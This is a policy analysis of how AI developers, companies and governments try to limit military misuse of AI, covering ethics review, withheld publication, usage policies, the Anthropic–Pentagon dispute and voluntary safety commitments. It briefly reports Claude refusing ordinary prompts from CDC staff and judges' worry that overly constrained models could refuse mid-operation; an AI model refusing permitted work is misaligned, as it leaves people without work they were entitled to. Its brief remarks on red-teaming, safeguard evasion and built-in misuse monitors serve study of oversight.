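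Developers know what the technology can do, but they usually need help from lawyers, social scientists and likely users, and for military risks also from someone who knows about weapons and arms control. Together they have to establish whether the work is legal, whether it is ethically acceptable (for example, whether a human would remain responsible for any use of force) and whether the system is reliable and secure. They also need to consider whether harm could come from a design flaw, from the wrong people obtaining the system or from misuse by a legitimate owner. These risks need different remedies, since better testing, for example, does not prevent theft.

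Organizations have several instruments for this work:

- In an ethics review, a board at a university, company or funding body examines a project and may ask for changes.
- An impact assessment works through a product's effects on the people it touches. Google, for example, had a non-profit organization carry out a human rights assessment that fed into the design of one product.
- A foresight exercise uses expert discussion, scenarios or formal models to work out how people might use an invention. In one version, a "red team" looks for ways to misuse it and a "blue team" looks for ways to stop them.
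- Training teaches students and staff to recognize such problems in their own work.

Codes of conduct and technical standards can spread the results across many organizations.

### An illustration: software that follows a person

In a hypothetical case, a university group has written software that lets a small drone follow one person and find them again after they pass behind a tree. The group wants to use it to film skiers and to keep lost hikers in sight.

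The group's leader invites a mountain rescuer, a privacy lawyer, a drone manufacturer and a former army officer to discuss it. The rescuer says that searchers constantly lose sight of people under trees. The officer points out that soldiers also hide from drones under trees. Detecting people under trees is therefore both the feature that would help rescuers most and the most dangerous one.

They list the possible harms and ask how likely each one is, how bad it would be, and how much the software would add to what people can already get. A stalker can already buy a drone that follows someone across open ground, so the software would add a little. An armed group whose drones lose their targets in woodland might gain much more. Nobody in the room can reliably estimate that gain, but they still have to choose among four main options, some of which they can combine.

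| Decision | What the group would do | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign | Make the drone follow only someone carrying a paired radio tag | Most lost hikers have no tag, and anyone with the source code could remove the requirement |
| Staged release | Give the software to rescue services first, and to others later if no misuse appears | An approved user could leak it |
| Withheld publication | Publish the method and results without the code or trained parameters | Other researchers could not fully check the work, and a skilled team could rebuild it |
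| Abandonment | Stop the project | Rescuers would lose a useful tool, and another laboratory might publish something similar |

The group might reasonably publish the paper without the code, lend rescue services a working copy, and sell only the version that needs a tag. If someone later found the software on an attack drone, the group would have to repeat the steps.

Such a paper could probably be published without doing any of this. The natural place for it is CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference. *Atomist or Holist?* (2022) reports that CVPR adopted guidelines in 2022 under which it "strongly encourages" authors to discuss the consequences of their work, which leaves the choice to them.

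A company can also remove a restriction it has built into a product. DJI programmed its drones not to fly in certain zones, partly to keep them away from conflict areas and critical infrastructure. In January 2025 it replaced most of these blocks in the United States with warnings that pilots can dismiss.

The procedure also doesn't settle whether military use counts as a harm. A laboratory in Kyiv could follow the same steps conscientiously and give the software to the Ukrainian army. Many American companies would also accept military use, judging by the interviews in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025). No interviewee called the ethics of the Pentagon's military use of AI an absolute "deal breaker", although several distinguished dual-use products from ones made specifically for combat. The study was about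 how to attract such companies, so the ones it reached may already have been open to the work.

### Three claims about arms control

Boulanin and colleagues argue that responsible innovation can address or bypass the conceptual, sequencing and political difficulties they see in arms control. It handles some of these better than others.

They say responsible innovation helps with the conceptual difficulty because it brings in people who understand the technology and looks at one application at a time. This is an advantage, since the group with the tracking software could decide what to do without defining AI or agreeing with 127 other parties on what makes a weapon autonomous. Ideas developed for civilian AI can also reach armed forces. In 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted principles very similar to civilian ones, including that users should be able to switch a system off.

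But bringing more kinds of experts into the discussion does not make them agree about the danger. SIPRI asked experts from government, universities, companies and civil society how generative AI had affected different threats. Nine of the 14 who answered about cyberspace thought it had introduced new threats, compared with three of the 11 who answered about physical attacks. SIPRI also found that experts tended to judge a risk by what they knew best. AI researchers worried that models would make biological weapons easier to build, while biosecurity experts pointed out that an attacker would still need money, skill and the intention to use them.

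SIPRI replies that such disagreement need not prevent action, because the same practices can address most of the risks. That is true of general habits such as testing and consulting outsiders, but less true of the decisions that follow. SIPRI notes that releasing advanced AI openly could help armed forces and criminals, while restricting it could push countries that feel left behind toward other destabilizing weapons. A developer deciding whether to publish has to judge which danger is greater.

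Developers can act during research, years before a treaty could be in force. A laboratory can withhold a file the same day it decides to. But developers know least about a technology's uses when it is easiest to change. The British scholar David Collingridge described this dilemma in 1980, and it applies to AI too. When OpenAI tested its early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 for misuse, it concentrated on malicious software and misleading political content. It later found uses it had not expected, including spam for a dubious medical product and racist role-play.

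Developers can correct such mistakes by repeating the assessment if they still control the product. OpenAI could change the rules for GPT-3 because customers reached it through the company's interface, but the university group could not do the same once strangers had downloaded its code.

The weakest claim is the political one, that voluntary principles would persuade wary participants to join because the stakes are low. Boulanin and colleagues hoped for this in 2020, and it may be true of discussions between individuals. Students from China, Iran and the United States have attended UN workshops on the subject, but they did not speak for their governments.

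Governments have since made the subject political anyway. In January 2025 the new US administration revoked an order that encouraged companies to work with the government on preventing AI misuse. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that some of the companies' safeguards were partisan and limited free speech. European attitudes to military research have also shifted since Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Germany began to reconsider the "civil clauses" that keep some of its universities out of military work, and the European Commission proposed opening its next research program, due to start in 2028, to dual-use projects. A researcher who refused military work as irresponsible in 2020 might now hear from a funder that accepting it is responsible.

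### What SIPRI and the UN learned from the AI community

From 2022 to 2025, SIPRI and UNODA ran an EU-funded program to interest civilian AI developers in these risks. By SIPRI's count, it included seven dialogues between experts from different fields, six closed roundtables with companies, five workshops for graduate students, four meetings with professors and two public panels. More than 200 experts contributed.

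The student workshops lasted two days. The first, in Malmö in November 2023, had 24 participants, and those in Tallinn and Lisbon the next year had 18 each, according to UNODA's record of the program's events, *Supporting AI practitioners in addressing critical risks* (2025). In Tallinn and Lisbon, the students assessed the risks of fictional projects themselves and took part in red-team and blue-team exercises. The organizers drew on this experience to produce teaching material, UNODA's *Handbook on Responsible Innovation in AI for International Peace and Security* (2025), which explains how decisions about developing and sharing research affect the risk of misuse.

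Large companies were the best equipped. They can hire specialists in biology or cybersecurity to test what information a model can provide and whether users can get around its safeguards. They filter dangerous material out of training data and model answers, and monitor for suspicious use. Boston Dynamics, which makes robot dogs, developed ways to detect when someone has attached a weapon to one. Companies told SIPRI that such measures had let them detect or quickly stop many forms of misuse, but that filters also blocked harmless requests and could miss unforeseen attacks.

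Outsiders have trouble checking these accounts because the companies publish few technical details. Company representatives said that disclosing more could help attackers evade the safeguards, so they preferred to share information with each other and with government agencies. The danger is real, but companies can also use it as an excuse to avoid scrutiny.

Smaller companies generally had no staff to do this work. They asked for checklists, self-assessments and simple ways to screen customers. With a checklist, a small business might notice that its tracking software could help an army, but somebody would still have to decide whether to turn down the sale.

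In universities the problem was partly incentives. Many large universities have boards that can advise on misuse, but researchers usually have to approach them. Professors said that scholars, especially junior ones, often published without consulting a board, sometimes even when they had a duty to. Universities promote people for publishing and give them no credit for caution. Technical degrees seldom cover misuse either, though SIPRI names New York University, Delft, Umeå and Tallinn University of Technology as exceptions. Doctoral students in theoretical fields said it took a lot of imagination to see how their work could cause harm.

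These findings help identify obstacles but cannot show how common they are. The organizers invited the experts and chose the students partly for their motivation, so the participants were probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues. Some also had reasons to slant their accounts, since large companies benefit from appearing careful and small ones that want help benefit from stressing how few resources they have. The professors' remarks about skipped reviews are perhaps more credible, because they reflect badly on the professors' own profession.

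The program also did not measure whether anyone behaved differently afterward. A student might have left Lisbon able to assess a drone's risks and still published the code a year later because a job depended on it. Testing the effect would require following participants and comparable non-participants for several years and recording what they did with risky projects.

### Whether ethics review changes research

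A few studies come closer to measuring effects on research, mostly at the conferences where AI researchers publish much of their work. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, good and bad. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) explains that authors could comply by writing that their work had no foreseeable consequences for society.

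Reviewers could also flag a paper for ethical concerns. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports that the conference sent 13 flagged papers to ethics advisers, then rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact statement or removed problematic data. The review therefore affected only a small share of what NeurIPS published, since the conference had received more than 9,000 submissions. The advisers saw only papers that had already done well in technical review. Revising a statement also leaves the experiment unchanged, and researchers can post a rejected paper online. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) describes how the next year's organizers dropped the separate statement and put questions about responsible research into a checklist.

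*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) follows papers with ethics flags through later resubmissions. According to the paper, earlier studies looked at single rounds of review or at ethical practice in general, and left open whether the reviews shaped research. Any conference review is limited in what it can change, because by then researchers have usually finished the experiments and may already have put the code online.

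Ethics review can change a project more easily before funding is released. At Stanford University, applicants for certain AI grants had to satisfy an Ethics and Society Review panel before receiving the money. *ESR* (2021), an evaluation of the process, found that in 58 percent of responses, researchers said it had influenced their project's design. The figure was 67 percent among those who had gone back and forth with the panel. Of ten researchers interviewed, four named a specific change they had made and five thought nothing had changed. One of the four was considering reorienting the whole project around privacy, and another paid more attention to their project's dual-use nature.

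Researchers gave these reports about a panel that controlled their funding, and there was no comparison group, so the true effect may be smaller. But studies of review can also miss projects that researchers drop or change because they expect questions. One Stanford participant mentioned thinking about the panel while still brainstorming. A funder still probably has a better chance of changing a project than a conference does, because a funder can ask for changes before the work begins.

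Authors can also recognize a danger without doing anything about it, and conference rules put little pressure on them to act. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025), an audit of how papers on AI agents for cyberattacks discuss ethics, compared the 2026 rules of six security conferences. All six could reject a paper for breaking their ethics requirements, but only one required every paper to discuss how to reduce harm, and none required every paper to discuss dual use.

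It is also unclear what the rules are supposed to achieve. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026) inferred the goals of the ethics rules at four leading security and privacy conferences from calls for papers, review forms and 20 interviews, because the rules can't be evaluated without knowing their goals. A rule meant to make authors think could succeed even if nobody changed an experiment. That would be a poor result for arms control. None of these studies measured whether review had kept a technology out of military use.

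### Holding back publication

OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-2, a model that could write coherent text, is the best-known case of publication restraint in AI. In February 2019 the company released a small version but held back the full model, its training code and key parts of its data because it feared people would use them for fake news, spam and impersonation. Two Brown University graduates released a similar model that August, so OpenAI's restraint kept this capability from the public for about six months. OpenAI released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have given others time to prepare, or the model may never have been very dangerous.

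Restraint is also hard to distinguish from commercial self-interest. When OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through its own interface in 2020, it cited safety but had commercial reasons too. Most developers of leading models now keep their training code private, and much of that secrecy would probably continue even if nobody worried about misuse.

Researchers can publish only part of a result. The team that showed how a drug-discovery model could design toxic molecules described the general logic of the experiment but left out details that would help someone repeat it. This warned other scientists without giving them instructions. The compromise is sensible when the missing details are hard to work out, but it offers little protection if a competent reader could fill them in within a week.

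### Why voluntary restraint falls short

SIPRI, which has promoted responsible innovation since 2020, concludes that self-governance "will not be sufficient" to deal with these risks in time. It describes a collective action problem in which everyone would benefit from caution but each developer gains by moving first.

Suppose two laboratories have each written the same kind of drone-tracking software. If both hold back their code, an armed group has to write its own. If only one holds back, the group can use the other's code, and the first has given up recognition without preventing anything. Each therefore has a reason to publish before the other, even if both would prefer to keep the code private.

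Companies face the same pressure with more money at stake. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google and Anthropic reportedly released their own products earlier than planned. OpenAI also lost many of its safety and risk evaluation staff, partly because they disagreed with how carefully the company tested its models.

SIPRI wants governments to set minimum standards so that careful developers do not lose out to careless ones. It says governments could begin without an international agreement by funding independent testing facilities and getting universities to teach responsible innovation. A ministry could also make ethics review a condition of research grants for every applicant. But these measures would not bind a laboratory in another country that had written the same software.

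## Conditions that AI companies place on military use

A company that runs a model on its own servers can set conditions on military use, while a laboratory that publishes its code gives up control of it. The company puts these conditions in a usage policy, which customers accept when they sign up. A ban on some military uses limits conduct, as treaties between states can, but a company can adopt one without any government's consent.

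### How a company enforces a condition

An AI company writes a policy for all its customers and turns it into contract terms, which a large customer such as a defense ministry can negotiate. Once the customer starts using the service, software scans its requests and staff look at suspicious ones. If the customer has broken the terms, the company can block certain functions or suspend the service.

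In 2025, Microsoft enforced its terms against Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, but only after journalists had found a breach. The Guardian reported in August that the unit was keeping recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and in September, after a review, it switched off some of the unit's storage and AI services. By then, the unit had reportedly moved the recordings elsewhere. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's files.

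Suppliers see even less on classified networks. In 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in a lawsuit that Anthropic brought against the Department of War. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* describes one such case, Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude model for national-security customers. After delivering it, Anthropic can't read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A built-in monitor gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. Lin called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". If an official had violated it, Anthropic would probably have found out only through news reports, if at all.

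Resellers put more distance between the supplier and the user. The Pentagon got Claude Gov through partner companies, which had agreed to the usage policy themselves. According to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, an Anthropic executive once questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to one of the department's software vendors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. Michael still listed the episode among his reasons for distrusting Anthropic, so even asking how a customer uses a model can damage the customer's trust in the supplier.

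A company that releases a model's weights can't monitor how others use the model or suspend their access to it. Meta's license for its Llama models prohibited military use, but in 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted one for military intelligence work. Meta said this was unauthorized and could do little else. Other developers set no such condition. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in 2025 under a standard software license that allows any use. An army that dislikes a supplier's terms can therefore run an open model on its own computers, if it can accept somewhat weaker performance.

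A military can also buy from a competitor with looser terms. This probably weakens companies' conditions most, because it gives every company a reason to relax its own.

### How the terms loosened

Four leading American developers have relaxed their terms for military customers since 2024.

| Developer | Earlier restriction | Change | What it still restricted afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No use for "military and warfare" | Removed in January 2024 | Developing or using weapons; by October 2025, also national-security work it had not approved |
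| Google | No AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms | Removed in February 2025 | Nothing specific to weapons in its principles, only general promises such as human oversight |
| Meta | No military use of Llama | Exception for US agencies and contractors in November 2024, later extended to some allies | Military use by everyone else |
| Anthropic | Its commercial usage policy | Looser terms for national-security customers, which by January 2026 allowed offensive cyber operations | Lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans |

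OpenAI said in 2024 that it wanted clearer rules, citing its cybersecurity work with a Pentagon research agency as an example. By the end of that year it was working with Anduril, a weapons company, on defenses against drones. When Google dropped its 2018 pledge, two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together. They may well have believed this, but Google also wanted to sell to those governments, so the stated reason is hard to test.

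Companies' published policies are also a poor guide to what a government customer may do, because defense ministries negotiate their own contracts, which outsiders seldom see. In early 2026, OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, with some stated exceptions, while its general policy still barred the use of weapons.

On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Until then, each company had negotiated its own limits with the Pentagon. Under the order, a company that wanted a contract could not set limits beyond those in the law.

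### Anthropic's two exceptions

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and Lin found that officials had not treated these restrictions as a security problem. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic one of the contracts worth up to $200 million.

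The disagreement began that fall, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. From December to March, Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language. Lin described their correspondence as consistently respectful.

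Amodei defended the two exceptions on different grounds. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) argued against fully autonomous weapons because today's models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets with no human involved, an objection that would disappear if the technology improved enough. Amodei did not object to the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine, and he thought fully autonomous ones might one day prove critical to national defense. He offered to help make the models more reliable, but the department did not accept.

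The objection to surveillance was legal and political. Agencies can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Amodei argued that AI could combine such records into a detailed picture of anyone's life and that the law had not caught up, a problem that better models would make worse.

The Pentagon mainly objected to a supplier setting limits at all. At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but he said that other vendors had never raised them and that no vendor would ever hold a veto over the department. Michael also had a practical complaint. He said Anthropic executives had stated in December that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception, which would be unworkable for an officer with a missile on the way. Lin found no evidence that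 Anthropic had asked for any role in operations beyond the usage policy.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods needed for national defense. Amodei pointed out that these threats amounted to calling Claude both a danger and essential. He refused the terms on February 26 and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

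### The government's response

More than an hour before the deadline, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency in a social media post to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for departments such as the Pentagon to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it, including business unrelated to defense. The government formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on March 3 under two laws intended to protect government systems from sabotage. Amodei said the government had never before applied the label to an American company.

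The effects spread well beyond the military. The Treasury, the State Department and the office that manages federal employees were among the agencies that stopped using Claude within days. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the measures. The company estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they stayed in force. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) tried to reassure customers that the formal designation covered only work done directly under Pentagon contracts, a much narrower scope than Hegseth had announced.

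The government kept dealing with Anthropic anyway. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing "I think we are very close here." In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with strong hacking abilities, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun using it. Lin thought these dealings were inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. The contacts also show how much the government still wanted the product.

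OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break, and said the deal also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. But the limit on autonomous weapons applied where law or department policy already required human control, and department policy requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is not a ban. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater". He was criticizing a competitor that had just taken his customer, but a limit that repeats existing policy binds the Pentagon only as long as it keeps that policy. After public criticism, OpenAI said it had added explicit wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans. Elon Musk's company xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard a few days before the deadline.

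### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued on March 9 in two courts, because the two laws send challenges to different places. The table compares the results.

| | District court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | August 27, 2026, by Judge Lin | September 25, 2026, by two votes to one |
| What it reviewed | Designation under a 2010 law, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors | Designation under a 2018 law |
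| Result | For Anthropic on nearly all claims | For the government |
| Main reason for the penalty, according to the court | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of contract terms |
| Risk from Claude | No evidence that Anthropic would sabotage it | Reasonable to fear that its restrictions could disrupt operations |

Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and had given it no chance to respond beforehand, both in violation of the Constitution. The case for the designation was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Hegseth had announced the result. Michael first warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. After the evidence showed that it could not, government lawyers argued that the company might slip something harmful into a future version. Lin replied that the department and its cloud providers test each new version before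 using it. She rejected only one of Anthropic's main claims, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The appeals court had already refused in April to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against court supervision of military purchasing during a war. In September, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the designation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that "overly constrained" models could shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail.

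A model could fail in this way even if Anthropic had no remote switch, because models can refuse requests they were trained to avoid. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. The episode supports Katsas's worry about reliability but does not show that the company was hostile. A buyer can test for unwanted refusals before putting a model into service.

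Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary in key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words point to different threats. The 2010 law concerns sabotage by "an adversary" and the 2018 law sabotage by "any person", which made the 2018 law easier to apply to an American supplier.

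On October 13, Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not announced a decision by November 20. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that had favored the executive.

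For now, Anthropic has won back the right to sell to other agencies and to do ordinary business with military contractors, but the designation under the 2018 law keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's own systems.

### What each side could do

Anthropic withheld its product, although this hurt the company considerably, but it could not stop the Pentagon from using AI in ways Anthropic objected to, because other companies were willing to sell. Nobody has shown that Anthropic's two conditions prevented any use of AI, although they may have discouraged some uses while in force.

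The company did have some leverage, because replacing a model that many systems depend on takes time. Michael said in June that the department had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic, MeriTalk reported. The government's interest in Mythos suggests that leverage also depends on how far a company leads its rivals. A supplier with an ordinary product would have had less leverage and might have given in before the deadline.

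The government had three ways to get around the conditions. It could buy from someone else, which both sides agreed was legal. It could punish the company, and the two courts disagree about whether it did so legally. Or it could compel the company to supply the model, which Hegseth threatened but did not attempt. It is unclear whether the Defense Production Act would allow this, since an order to drop contract terms or retrain a model is different from an order to deliver steel. Buying from someone else was enough to get the Pentagon a model without Anthropic's conditions. The punishment mattered mostly as a warning to other suppliers, and trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment.

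Anthropic could at least refuse in public and sue. A Chinese developer would be much less able to do so, since a 2017 law requires Chinese organizations to support the state's intelligence work. Company conditions are therefore likely to restrain some armed forces more than others. Anthropic's terms applied to the Pentagon but had no effect on an army using a Chinese model, whereas a treaty could in principle bind rivals equally.

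Companies have more success with restrictions that their own government agrees with. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. No American official tried to stop it. So a company can readily deny its product to a foreign army but has trouble limiting its own government's use of it.

### Who should set the limits

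The case against company conditions starts with accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut a department's budget, but the public has no say in who runs Anthropic. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. Someone who likes these two conditions might still object to another company's. For example, an owner could refuse to support a particular war or favor one ally over another. Armed forces also combine products from many suppliers, and a commander can't easily keep track of a different set of moral conditions for each one.

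Amodei accepted part of this argument. He wrote that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He defended the conditions by arguing that a company may decide what it sells. On this view the conditions were not a veto, because the Pentagon could use another supplier and Anthropic had offered to help it switch.

The accountability argument is strongest where a company could interfere with a system already in use. If Anthropic had been able to switch Claude off during a battle, the government would have had good reason to remove it. Declining a contract takes much less control away from elected officials. But the difference shrinks if one company's model becomes so much better than the rest that a refusal leaves an army without an adequate substitute.

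Supporters of company limits also point out that "lawful" can be a weak standard. The executive branch usually decides for itself what the law allows in war and intelligence, often in secret, and courts seldom review its decisions. No treaty prohibits autonomous weapons, so a promise to obey the law does not rule them out. Anthropic's contract was one of the few documents that ruled them out, at least for one product. But the lack of a law can also be an argument against company limits, since it may mean that elected representatives have considered a ban and decided against it.

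Anthropic has a stronger claim to set limits on the use of its models in weapons than in surveillance. A manufacturer knows how its product fails, and a warning that a model can't be trusted to choose targets is like a load limit on a crane. The buyer may still decide to take the risk, but it would be odd to require the manufacturer to take part. On surveillance, Anthropic has no special knowledge of how much privacy Americans should give up for security. It can reasonably refuse to help, as any citizen might, but it has a weaker claim to settle the question for everyone else.

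Forcing a company to sell is harder to justify than buying from a willing one. Governments compel production in emergencies, and a state facing invasion might reasonably demand the best available model. But in February 2026 the Pentagon had other suppliers, as Hegseth said. Compulsion could also make the product worse, because the engineers the military relied on for updates and repairs would believe it was unsafe.

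### Pressure from employees

Staff can push a company to adopt conditions or keep them. AI companies compete for a small number of skilled people, so the threat to leave gives staff some influence. The best-known success was at Google in 2018. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published the pledge on weapons that it later removed. The program continued after the protest. Palantir took over much of the work, and the Maven Smart System is now in wide use.

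Later protests achieved less. In 2019, Microsoft employees objected to a $479 million contract to adapt the company's headsets for soldiers. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedom, and the company kept the contract. Google fired about 50 people in April 2024 after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and also kept the contract. Microsoft fired several protesters in 2025 in the months before it cut off services to Unit 8200. It cut them off after the press reports, so it is hard to judge how much, if at all, the protests influenced the decision.

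Google's employees had several advantages in 2018. The contract was small, the company had little other military business, and few competitors were ready to call it unpatriotic. By 2026 all the leading American developers were selling to the Pentagon, and a company that gave up a contract risked the treatment Anthropic had received.

Employees of OpenAI and Google nevertheless supported Anthropic in both courts, in a personal capacity. In the San Francisco case, 38 people working in AI warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's dangers, and Lin cited their brief when she ruled that the measures had chilled speech. Their support may have helped Anthropic in court, but OpenAI still went ahead with its own Pentagon contract.

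## Joint industry commitments, technical standards and outside audits

Customers would find it harder to avoid a company's conditions if every leading company accepted the same rule. But each company would have to trust its rivals to follow the rule unless outsiders could check that they did. Since 2023, companies, governments and researchers have tried joint promises, technical standards from professional bodies, and tests or audits by outsiders.

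| | Who writes the rule | Who checks it | What follows a breach | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint promises | Companies and the governments that host a summit | Each company, though researchers grade what it publishes | Criticism | Not mentioned |
| Technical standards | Committees of experts, often sent by national standards bodies | Certifiers whom the company hires | Loss of a certificate | Usually allowed, with no special limits |
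| Outside tests and audits | The auditor and the company, by agreement | The auditor | A critical report, sometimes with parts removed | Mostly not examined |

### Promises made in Seoul and Paris

In May 2024, 16 companies agreed to safety commitments at an AI summit in Seoul, and the number later grew to 20. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable", and to explain how it would stay below them. If it could not stay below them, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

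That promise is strongly worded, but each company sets its own thresholds, so two companies could keep it and behave quite differently. Publishing a framework is about the easiest commitment for a company to keep and for outsiders to check. Yet according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the 20 companies had not published one by November 2025, including all three Chinese companies it names as signers.

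The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9, 2026, at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron. Six states and ten companies signed, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026). The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. The list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omits one company, Sakana AI. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* reports that the declaration is open to new signers, which may explain the extra states.

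The Paris text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Developers promise to disclose known risks, to be able to shut down models within their control, and to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They only have to do this in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company could sign without changing anything. A firmer passage commits signers to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize, with independent evaluation. That could matter in countries that have such standards, but the text names nobody to check compliance and sets no penalty. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth.

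Neither the Seoul nor the Paris promises restrict armed forces. The Paris Call covers the danger that someone will use a model for a cyberattack or to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But a company that signed would not be in breach if an army used its model to choose targets.

A company can also withdraw a promise. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind, and it later signed a version of this commitment in Seoul. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that stopping alone would do little good if competitors continued. Organizers of a public statement against the company cited the decision nine months later, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

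It is hard to say whether this broke the Seoul commitment, because Anthropic also decides which risks count as intolerable. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds the same problem throughout the industry. AI companies alone define safety, judge whether they have achieved it, and revise their commitments, with no forum in which they must justify themselves.

### Grading companies on their promises

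Outside researchers have tried to do some of the checking. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined eight commitments that the Biden administration obtained from AI companies, starting in July 2023. They turned the wording into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a program to detect insider threats, and searched the public documents of all 16 signers, up to the end of 2024, for evidence on each indicator. Two researchers scored every case separately. They agreed on about three-quarters of the cases, and the whole team settled the rest.

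The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI the highest at 83 percent and Apple the lowest at 13 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights (the trained parameters) from theft, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 percent, which does not match the company scores it reports.) Protecting weights may be the most important of the eight commitments for arms control, because an army that steals them gets the model without any of the developer's conditions.

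A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. A company might protect its model weights well but have good reason not to disclose how. High scores can also mislead. Companies averaged 92 percent on labeling AI-made sound and images, largely because Wang and colleagues gave full marks to companies that made no models that generate them.

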